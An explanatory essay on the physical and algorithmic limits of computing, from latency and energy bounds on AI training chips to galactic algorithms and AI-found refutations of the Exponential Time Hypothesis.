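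Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on the growth rate of FlashAttention's memory traffic for every size of fast memory. Using the hardware better can still reduce the traffic. *FlatAttention* (2026) lets processing units on a chip share blocks instead of each fetching its own, which in theory cuts main-memory traffic by a further factor of 6.6 for a text of 4,096 tokens. This is consistent with the proof because sharing in effect gives the units a larger fast memory. But such programs have to suit particular chips. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that fast-memory sizes differ between GPU generations and that older chips cannot use the 8-bit speedups in FlashAttention's third version.

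### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a program has a limited effect on the whole. When Dao and colleagues used FlashAttention to train BERT-large on texts of 512 tokens, training was only 15 per cent faster than the previous record. Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among N processors and the rest must run serially, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

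Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 95 hours of that work can be divided among processors. With 100 processors, the job takes 5.95 hours, a speedup of 16.8. With 1,000, it takes about 5.1 hours, a speedup of 19.6. Adding more processors can't bring the time below 5 hours, because the remaining work is serial. A new algorithm that reduced the serial part to one hour would raise the maximum speedup from 20 to 100.

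In 1988 John Gustafson replied that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. If only the parallel part grows, 100 processors can do about 95 times as much work in the same 100 hours. That assumption is realistic for web search, where a computer can handle each query separately, but less so for training a single AI model, because larger models usually have more layers and need more updates, so the serial part grows too.

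### The largest training run that can finish in three months

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how far this serial part limits AI training. The forward and backward passes in each update must go through the network one layer at a time, and each batch of tokens needs the weights from the previous update.

They count four successive matrix multiplications per layer, two in each direction. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, however small it is, because starting a calculation and exchanging results between chips both cause delays. With 100 layers, an update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 9 × 10^15 tokens. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would have about 4.4 × 10^14 parameters, and training would take

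6 × parameters × tokens ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Under these assumptions, no number of additional chips would allow a larger run.

Chips start to stand idle in much smaller runs. Dividing a calculation among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece. A piece with d^3 multiplications requires moving data in proportion to d^2, so halving d doubles the data moved per multiplication. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. To keep it busy with 8-bit numbers, the matrices must be about 900 entries wide, and the links between chips are slower still. In simulated three-month runs on H100s, once the runs reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach roughly this size around 2027 if they kept growing 4.2-fold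 a year.

These thresholds could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. Money may also run out first, since 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Larger batches and fewer layers

The largest run that latency allows is proportional to

(batch size × duration)² ÷ (number of layers × delay)²

Increasing the batch size tenfold would raise the limit by a factor of 100, and halving the number of layers would raise it by a factor of four.

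Developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because a larger batch only gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights. In a model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, an update with batch size b achieves a fraction 1/(1 + c/b) of the greatest possible improvement, where c is the critical batch size. This fraction is 50 per cent at b = c and 80 per cent at b = 4c. Raising the batch size from c to 4c therefore quadruples the tokens per update but reduces the number of updates by less than 40 per cent.

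Their main calculation assumes that c grows as the sixth root of training computation. An earlier DeepSeek study found that c grows roughly as the cube root. At that rate, utilisation would start to fall at 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28.

Later evidence lies between the two. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted rule that puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens. If D grows as the square root of computation, the critical batch size grows as computation to the power 0.24. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical batch size follows a power of the amount of data. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) derives a square-root rule, close to D^0.47, by assuming that the critical batch size rises with the square root of progress during a run. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) treats batch size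 and the number of updates as separate terms in a scaling law, and its results match earlier findings on the critical batch size.

The sixth-root assumption therefore looks too pessimistic. At 9 × 10^15 tokens, the fitted rule gives a critical batch of about 700 million tokens, 180 times the 4 million in the calculation above. With 100 layers, that would raise the latency limit by a factor of more than 10,000, although larger models would probably need more layers. This is also a very large extrapolation, since *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applied the rule to runs of at most 152 billion tokens, about 60,000 times fewer.

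It is less clear how far developers can reduce the number of layers. A model with fewer but wider layers is easier to divide among chips, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much performance it would lose.

Developers can also use extra chips to shorten each update, which brings a run closer to the latency limit but doesn't change the limit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) projects that arranging H100s for the shortest update instead of the highest efficiency would make updates 1.67 to 3.75 times as fast at the same batch size. The largest gain, for a model with 70 billion parameters, would take eight times as many GPUs, so each GPU would do less than half as much useful work per second.

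Better software can remove some of the delay in starting a calculation, but it cannot make signals travel faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the shortest delay possible with anything like present technology is about 0.9 microseconds. Reducing the delay to that would raise the limit 100-fold. Light travels 270 metres in that time, so chips on opposite sides of a large data centre would barely have time to exchange a message and a reply.

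An algorithm can avoid some of these exchanges, and geometry leaves a lot of room to do so. By Fisher's formula, 2 × 10^31 operations in three-dimensional space need at least about 70 million successive steps, while the run at the latency limit performs about 900 billion matrix multiplications in succession. A training method with far fewer serial steps may therefore be possible, but nobody has shown that one exists. The machine running it would still have to release its heat through its surface, and the Hong-Kung bound would still apply wherever the method multiplied matrices in the standard way.

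## How far are today's chips from the physical limits?

Rubin, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2026, performs at most about 1.5 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule. The central estimate is that ordinary silicon technology can reach about 300 times that efficiency. The Landauer bound would allow efficiency thousands of times higher still, but not for machines that turn the energy of every signal into heat, as today's chips do.

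### The chips of 2026

A chip's energy efficiency is its speed in FLOP per second divided by its power in watts. Nvidia lists the peak speed of its Rubin chip as 35 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 4 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 4 × 10^15 at 16 bits. The company also advertises 50 × 10^15 at 4 bits, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that this figure is for a sparse mode, which skips values close to zero. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the chip's power rating at 2,300 watts, up from 1,800. MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) also lists 2,300 watts, compared with 700 for the H100 of 2022.

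| Precision | H100, FLOP per joule | Rubin, FLOP per joule | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 times |
| 8 bits | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 2.7 times |
| 4 bits | no 4-bit mode | 1.5 × 10^13 | |

At 16 bits, Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 but uses more than three times the power, so its efficiency is only 1.2 times as high. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that 16-bit efficiency had doubled every two years. At that pace, it would have risen almost fourfold between the two chips. Meta's MTIA chip reached 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits in 2024, more than Rubin reaches now. Most of Nvidia's recent efficiency gains have come from using fewer bits per number. A developer who moves from 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin gets about 11 times as many operations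 per joule.

These are peak figures for single chips. For a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, Nvidia specifies 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit FLOP per second, or 1.4 × 10^13 per joule. Cooling has typically taken 30 to 35 per cent of a data centre's power, but MUFG expects computing equipment to use more than 90 per cent of the power in centres designed for Rubin. Removing all the remaining overhead would therefore raise efficiency by only about a tenth.

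### Switches, wires and leaks

Nearly all processors use CMOS, in which each logic gate has two complementary groups of transistors. One group connects the gate's output to the power supply and the other connects it to ground, but only one group conducts at a time while the output is steady, so little current flows. When the output changes, the gate charges or discharges the output wire and the transistors attached to it, which turns electrical energy into heat.

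Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this technology can improve. Their model has two terms:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × L × C × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation, and the model counts one wire per switching transistor. Q is the energy of one transistor switching, L is the length of a wire, C is its capacitance per metre, and V is the voltage.

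The paper's range for Q is 3 × 10^(−20) to 10^(−18) joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound, because a transistor operating at the bound would make constant errors. Its minimum for N is 30, because a 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors and perhaps a tenth of them switch in any one operation. Its maximum is 3,000, to allow for the control circuits that real chips also need. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, whereas a 16-bit multiplier alone would need about 4,800.

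Wires have improved less than transistors. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and Ho and colleagues allow for at most a tenfold reduction. They calculated that the H100 charges roughly 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor, and assume this could fall to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but the difference between on and off is then so small that correcting the errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Ho and colleagues use a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

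Transistors also leak current when they are idle. With an older design that leaks 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a chip with 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts to leakage. FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised channel, can cut that loss to about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues therefore left leakage out.

With each input set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the model gives 52 attojoules (10^(−18) joules) per four-bit operation for the transistors and 55 for the wires, or about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. The researchers' central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10^15, because when they drew values at random from all the ranges, one of the two terms often came out large and dominated the total. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be anywhere from 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16.

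Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as the work of simple multiplication does. At 16 bits, their central estimate of the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency and about 170 times Rubin's. At 8 bits, the limit is about 415 times the H100's efficiency and 155 times Rubin's. At 4 bits, it is about 310 times Rubin's, with a one-standard-deviation range of 60 to 1,500. This ratio is larger than at 8 bits because halving the bits only doubles Rubin's speed, while under the squared relationship it quadruples the limit.

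Communication delays would still allow a three-month training run of 2 × 10^31 FLOP. That run would draw an average of 1.5 terawatts at Rubin's 16-bit efficiency, but about 9 gigawatts at the estimated CMOS limit, which is 170 times more efficient.

These figures cover arithmetic and the short wires around it, but not main memory. Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory. At 5 picojoules per bit, which Ho and colleagues list as typical for memory chips, that takes about 770 watts, a third of the chip's power. High-bandwidth memory probably uses less energy per bit. But if a program did use a third of the chip's power for memory, improving only the rest of the chip could raise total efficiency at most threefold.

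### Why another estimate allows only a factor of ten

In a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimated that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its limit. They start from thermal noise. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but heat lifts some electrons over it. Cutting this unwanted current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts at room temperature, so making the off-current a million times smaller than the on-current takes at least 0.36 volts. A complete logic gate with its wires uses 30 to 40 times the energy of the channels inside its transistors. Frank and Edwards found about a twofold improvement left on the semiconductor industry's roadmap, and perhaps a further fourfold before noise becomes a problem.

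Their factor covers only the energy of a logic gate, so it leaves out gains from better chip architecture. They compared the supercomputers ASCI Red (1997) and Frontier (2022), and attributed a 200-fold gain in efficiency to devices and a further 208-fold gain to architecture. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, include some architectural savings in N.

That difference explains only a small part of the gap. If a tenth of the H100's transistors are active, each 16-bit operation involves about 15,000 transistor switches, each using 48 attojoules, including the energy used in the wires. The middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges gives 4,800 switches at 0.36 attojoules each. The number of switches is about three times lower, while the energy per switch is about 130 times lower.

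The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about wires and voltage. Frank and Edwards calculate that conventional CMOS running at 0.245 volts could use about a sixth of the energy it needs at the end of the roadmap, for a total gain of around 12-fold. The middle of Ho and colleagues' voltage range is also 0.245 volts, but at that point they assume wires a fifth as long as the H100's, with a third of the capacitance per metre. The roadmap includes neither change, with the spacing of transistor gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and wire capacitance staying the same. Frank and Edwards' figure is therefore the better guide to the next decade of manufacturing, while Ho and colleagues' larger figure shows what CMOS might reach if manufacturers could make wires far smaller than they now plan to.

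### From erased bits to arithmetic

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, looked beyond CMOS to the Landauer bound, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. They added two erasures for intermediate results, and at 10 erasures per operation the bound is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 they took as the current level, and 6.6 above Rubin's 8-bit figure.

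A real multiplier erases more than 10 bits. Numbers in the 8-bit E4M3 format have 4-bit significands, and multiplying these is the most complex part of a floating-point multiplication, according to *Hardware Efficient Quantization for Green Custom Foundation Models*. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues use has 64 gates: 16 AND gates, 8 full adders of five gates each, and 4 half adders of two gates each. In an ordinary circuit, each gate overwrites its previous output without making use of the other bits in the circuit that determine it, so one multiplication can erase up to 64 bits.

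The circuit then adds the product to a running total. If the total has 32 bits, this takes 32 full adders, or 160 gates. Since a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, the average is about 112 gates per operation, not counting the circuits that handle exponents. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) found dedicated hardware at least 50 per cent less efficient with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which need these circuits, than with 8-bit integers. Around 100 erasures per operation is therefore more realistic for a conventional circuit, and lowers the ceiling to 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

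But 10 bits per operation is not a physical minimum either. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations, and the inputs contain 16 million bits at 8-bit precision. A machine that cleared every intermediate result reversibly and erased only the inputs would erase 0.008 bits per operation. The figure of 10 applies to an unusual machine that is almost perfectly reversible inside each operation but erases its inputs after every one.

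The table puts the estimates on one scale, at 8-bit precision.

| | FLOP per joule | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 0.4 |
| Rubin | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1 |
| H100 with tenfold better devices (Frank and Edwards) | 2.8 × 10^13 | 4 |
| Central CMOS limit (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10^15 | 155 |
| Landauer bound, 100 erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10^18 | 460,000 |
| Landauer bound, 10 erasures per operation (Davidson and colleagues) | 3 × 10^19 | 4 million |

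### Is the brain near the limit?

The CMOS limit and the Landauer bound differ by a factor of about 3,000 or more, and most of that gap is energy used to switch reliably and charge wires. A dispute about the efficiency of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, also depends mainly on whether a computer has to lose that energy. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell replied in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size.

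Cannell starts with the energy needed to make a bit reliable. A bit with an energy of 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer bound, is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and dependable logic takes about 1 electronvolt. Cannell then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use that energy to pass a bit on. For all the brain's wiring, this comes to about 1 watt. Cannell also treats each synapse, the connection between two neurons, as an analog multiplier, which needs about 100,000 charge carriers for 8 bits of precision because of noise. This adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain, compared with the roughly 10 watts Cannell assumes it uses for computing.

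The physicist David Wolpert gives some indirect support in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), where he says that the brain's very high energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has optimised its efficiency.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, objects to each step. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analog. A digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle release less than 0.32 electronvolts as heat, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. But that figure, like the 10 erasures of Davidson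 and colleagues, holds only for a circuit that clears its intermediate results reversibly.

Cannell replied that the claim had always been limited to conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed to state this more carefully. This settles the argument about thermodynamics in the critics' favour, but how good a conventional computer can be remains an open question.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes argues that even conventional wires don't have the limit Cannell describes. When the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire, so the bit isn't copied from tile to tile. Byrnes attributes the energy loss to a mismatch of voltages, because a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a signal above the noise. Since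 the energy grows with the square of the voltage, wires lose around 500,000 times more energy than they need to. Tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches could in principle close the gap, and some have worked in the laboratory, but Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

Biology gives another reason to doubt that the brain is near the Landauer bound. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules to transmit one spike, and that the cell then has to pump them back, along with thousands of ions. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that doing this with useful precision takes many particles. The commenter did not accept that this explains so many molecules. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist,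 also considers it very unlikely that the brain is near the bound.

We can roughly check the narrower claim by comparing the brain with chips. Frank and Edwards estimate that the brain's synapses fire about 700 trillion times a second, or 3.5 × 10^13 times per joule. If one firing counts as one 8-bit operation, the brain is 4.6 times as efficient as Rubin and about 34 times below the central CMOS limit. If it counts as ten operations, as Cannell allows, the brain is within a factor of four of that limit. Cannell's view of conventional machines is therefore plausible, but it depends on how much a synapse computes, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

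The answer to this dispute also matters less for the cost of AI than it might seem. A machine that matched a person while using 1,000 times the brain's power would need 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Hardware beyond conventional CMOS

Analog, reversible and thermodynamic hardware each avoid an assumption behind the CMOS limit. The advantage of analog circuits depends on precision, because thermal noise makes their energy use grow as kT × 4^(number of bits). At 4 bits, they use about 1/200 of the central CMOS estimate for one operation. At 8 bits they use a third of it, and at about 9 bits the two are equal. If every result must be readable at once with few errors, the two are equal at just under 5 bits. This comparison favours analog hardware because it compares an ideal analog device with a practical digital one and leaves out the energy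 of converting signals between analog and digital.

Reversible chips would recover the energy of their signals. An ordinary gate connects a wire abruptly to a fixed voltage and loses about half of CV² in each switch, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises slowly, so little energy is lost in the wire's resistance, and the charge later flows back to the supply. Switching ten times more slowly cuts the loss about tenfold, until leakage outweighs the savings.

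Frank and Edwards calculated that adiabatic CMOS could use about 400 times less energy per switch than conventional CMOS at the same voltage. They ran the comparison at 0.01 watts per chip, and it would take 230,000 such chips to use as much power as one Rubin. Their simple model also leaves out current that leaks through the transistors' gates and the extra circuits that reversible logic needs. In more detailed simulations of Sandia's manufacturing processes, a transistor in a simple memory circuit lost about 2 attojoules. The power supply has to be just as efficient. In a simulation with a simplified load, their design for one lost about 0.2 per cent of its stored energy per cycle.

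Measurements of complete chips could therefore look much worse. Cannell also points out that a conventional gate removes small errors every time it switches, whereas a reversible machine has to correct them separately, which erases bits. Wolpert says that physicists who study the energy of computation mostly regard reversible logic as a "non-starter".

Thermodynamic hardware uses thermal noise instead of suppressing it. Many statistical methods need random samples, which a digital chip produces by switching large numbers of transistors. A circuit that fluctuates at random can supply these samples directly. This saves energy only on sampling, so the benefit is small when sampling accounts for little of an application's total energy use.

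## How much can a better algorithm save?

Better software can save time and energy on an unchanged chip by using more of the chip's capacity, up to its peak speed, or by solving the task with fewer operations. The smallest number of operations a task needs limits the second kind of gain, and mathematicians know that number for only a few tasks. For many others they have relied on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 AI systems disproved one of the most widely used.

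### The same operations, 60,000 times faster

*There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) compares seven programs that multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on the same 18-core server. All seven use the standard method, so each performs the same 1.4 × 10^11 floating-point operations.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Speedup over Python | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
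| Python | 25,552 | 1 | 0.0006% |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 | 0.01% |
| C | 543 | 47 | 0.03% |
| C on all cores | 69.8 | 366 | 0.24% |
| Work split into blocks that fit in the caches | 3.8 | 6,727 | 4.3% |
| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 1.1 | 23,224 | 15% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 | 62,806 | 40% |

Python is slow here because it runs through an interpreter, which checks at every step what kind of value each variable holds. Using all 18 cores made the C program only 7.8 times as fast. Reusing data in the caches then made it another 18 times as fast, so the cores had probably spent most of their time waiting for memory. Vector instructions then let each core do the same operation on several numbers at once.

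The last program runs at 40 per cent of the processor's peak, so no rewriting that keeps the same operations can make it more than 2.5 times as fast. The C program could still become 3,300 times as fast, but a program that already uses a well-tuned library may have almost nothing to gain. Some tasks cannot reach the peak because of the lower bounds on data movement.

### Fewer operations

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can repeatedly divide large matrices into quarters and save an eighth of the multiplications at each level. For the matrices above, five levels reduce the total from 1.4 × 10^11 operations to 7.2 × 10^10, including the extra additions. Continuing the division all the way down takes about n^2.81 steps instead of n^3, so the saving grows with the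 size of the matrices, and hardware does not limit this kind of gain.

Gains from better algorithms are very uneven. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a series of methods for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enormously, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time method with a polynomial-time one. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware in 30 per cent of the families for inputs of a million items, and in 43 per cent for inputs of a billion.

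An algorithm with a lower growth rate saves a larger share of the steps on larger inputs. Going from n^2 to n log₂ n steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 at n = 1,000 and about 33 million at n = 10^9.

Sherry and Thompson compared worst-case step counts and left out constant factors, so their figures don't directly measure what users gained. The simplex method, for example, is usually fast despite its exponential worst case. A family of algorithms may have stopped improving because its best method is already close to the minimum number of steps, or because few people have worked on it.

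### Algorithms that need impossibly large inputs

Constant factors can make a theoretically faster algorithm useless. If the old method takes n^3 steps and the new one takes 10^12 × n^2, the new one takes fewer steps only when n exceeds 10^12. An n × n matrix of that size has more than 10^24 entries, which would fill over a trillion one-terabyte drives at one byte each.

Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it outperforms others only on inputs too large to occur in practice. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that multiplies two n-bit numbers in time proportional to n log n. Their proof covers only numbers longer than about 2^(7 × 10^38) bits, although they made little effort to lower that threshold. László Babai's algorithm for testing whether two networks have the same structure is another theoretical advance that doesn't compete with existing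 software. According to *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), Babai predicted that the methods behind it could never match the efficiency of the existing programs.

### Limits with a proof

Sorting is one of the few tasks whose minimum is known almost exactly. Suppose a program sorts n different numbers and learns about them only by comparing two at a time. The numbers can arrive in n! different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k sequences of results. If 2^k were less than n!, two different orders would produce the same sequence. The program would then rearrange both in the same way, and at least one would end up wrong. Therefore

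k ≥ log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n

Three numbers can be in six different orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so sorting them sometimes takes a third. By the same reasoning, sorting a billion numbers takes at least about 28.5 billion comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which combines ever longer sorted lists, needs at most 28.9 billion, so no other comparison method can reduce the worst-case number by more than 1.7 per cent.

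A program can avoid this bound by sorting without comparisons. To sort 32-bit whole numbers, it can distribute them into 256 piles by their last eight bits, collect the piles in order, and repeat with the next eight bits. Four passes sort the list, so each number moves only four times.

No method can take less time than it needs to read its input and write its output. A program that finds the largest of n numbers has to read them all, since any number it skipped could be the largest. A program that multiplies two n × n matrices has to write n^2 results. For the 4,096-wide matrices, no method can therefore improve on the standard one by more than a factor of roughly 4,096, and nobody knows how much of that is achievable. Long outputs can also force exponential time. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so listing the solution for 64 discs means writing 1.8 × 10^19 moves.

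Changing the task can lower these limits. Finding the exact share of voters who support a party requires asking all of them, but a random sample of about 10,000 usually gives the share to within one percentage point, however large the country.

The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, shows that a large enough increase in time makes more problems solvable. If f and g are ordinary functions such as powers or exponentials, and g grows faster than f × log f, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in g(n) steps but not in f(n) steps. So some problems can be solved in n^3 steps but not in n^2, and others can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

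The proof resembles the one for the halting function. Let D be a program that reads the text of any program p, runs p on that same text for f(n) steps, and returns the opposite answer. Simulating p takes D somewhat more than f(n) steps, so g has to be larger than f. No program q can give all the same answers as D within f(n) steps, because D returns the opposite of q's answer when given q's text.

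Theorists know from this theorem that Go on an n × n board takes exponential time under Japanese rules, because the game can encode every problem solvable in exponential time. The theorem guarantees that hard problems exist, but it does not show that 3-SAT is one of them.

### Limits that depend on an assumption

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in his blog post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds for most problems, so they assume that certain problems are hard and work out what follows. These results are called conditional lower bounds.

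For 3-SAT, trying every assignment takes 2^n steps for n variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618^n steps. At n = 100, this reduces 10^30 steps to 8 × 10^20. By 2019 the best method took about 1.307^n steps, or 4 × 10^11 for the same n. Each improvement lowered the base, but the time remained exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Under a stronger version, SETH, the base must get arbitrarily close to 2 as the number of variables allowed in each clause increases.

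Theorists prove conditional lower bounds using reductions, which are fast procedures that turn each instance of one problem into an instance of another. For example, one reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into a flat map of roughly s^2 points, which has a closed tour through every point exactly when the formula has a solution. If an algorithm could find such tours among N points in 2^(N^0.4) steps, it would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, which contradicts ETH. Hundreds of published lower bounds use similar arguments. In 2016 Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

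### How AI systems refuted the hypothesis

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026 and called the manuscripts it released "a form of raw research data". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day and gave a different algorithm. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words). Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

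Both algorithms count all the solutions of a formula, which also answers whether it has any. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^(O(n log log n ÷ √(log n)))

where m is the number of clauses and each O hides a constant. The first factor is polynomial. In the second, the exponent is n multiplied by a quantity that shrinks towards zero, so for any c the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn). It shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is 0.71 when n is a million, 0.36 when n is 10^100, and 0.16 when n is 10^1000.

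*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main method in OpenAI's paper, which gives a slightly weaker bound than the one above. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 and no clause connected the groups, a program could count the solutions of each group separately and multiply the results. That would take 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not divide like this, so the algorithm alters the formula in a way that depends on a number T. At T = 0 it is the original formula, and at certain other values it nearly separates into small groups. The count is a polynomial in T, so enough information about the polynomial at those other values determines the count at T = 0.

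Take the formula "(x or y) and (y or z)", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause "a or b" gets the score a + b − ab, which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the two scores and adding the products over all eight assignments gives the number of solutions, which is 5. Now replace y, in the second clause only, by (1 − T)y + Tz. The sum becomes

5 − 2T

At T = 1 the second clause contains only z. The formula then splits into "x or y", which has three solutions, and z, which has one, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2 there, so extending it back to T = 0 gives 5, the correct count.

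In a large formula, the groups can't be separated completely. Some clauses still depend on summaries of other groups, such as how many of their variables are true, and the algorithm has to try every combination of summary values. It also needs slopes and higher rates of change, which take many steps to compute because they mix the groups again. Smaller groups take less time to search but require more summaries. The proof shows how to balance the work so that searching the groups, trying the summary values and computing the rates of change each take far less than 2^n steps once n is large enough.

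Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables and repeatedly merges groups of them. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why the gain grows slowly. Each additional round of merging squares the number of tables the network needs and divides the exponent, measured per bit of data in the network, by a constant. If the constant is √2, halving the exponent takes two rounds and raises the number of tables to the fourth power. A network of 1,000 tables would have to grow to 10^12 tables for the first halving and to 10^48 for the second.

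Simpler proofs soon followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas are their own.

### No gain at any usable size

Neither algorithm speeds up any calculation that a real computer could perform. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two methods tries every assignment when a formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The other does the same below about 2^(10^10) variables. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the proof for formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables, and found that the proof guarantees no speedup over exhaustive search until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

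Anthropic's algorithm becomes useful at smaller input sizes, but they are still far too large for any computer. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin calculated that it overtakes the best earlier methods at about 2^33858 clauses, then improved the algorithm and lowered this threshold to 2^420, or about 10^126. By the holographic bound, a sphere the size of the observable universe can hold at most about 3 × 10^123 bits, so no machine in it could store such a formula. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate of the threshold is 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables.

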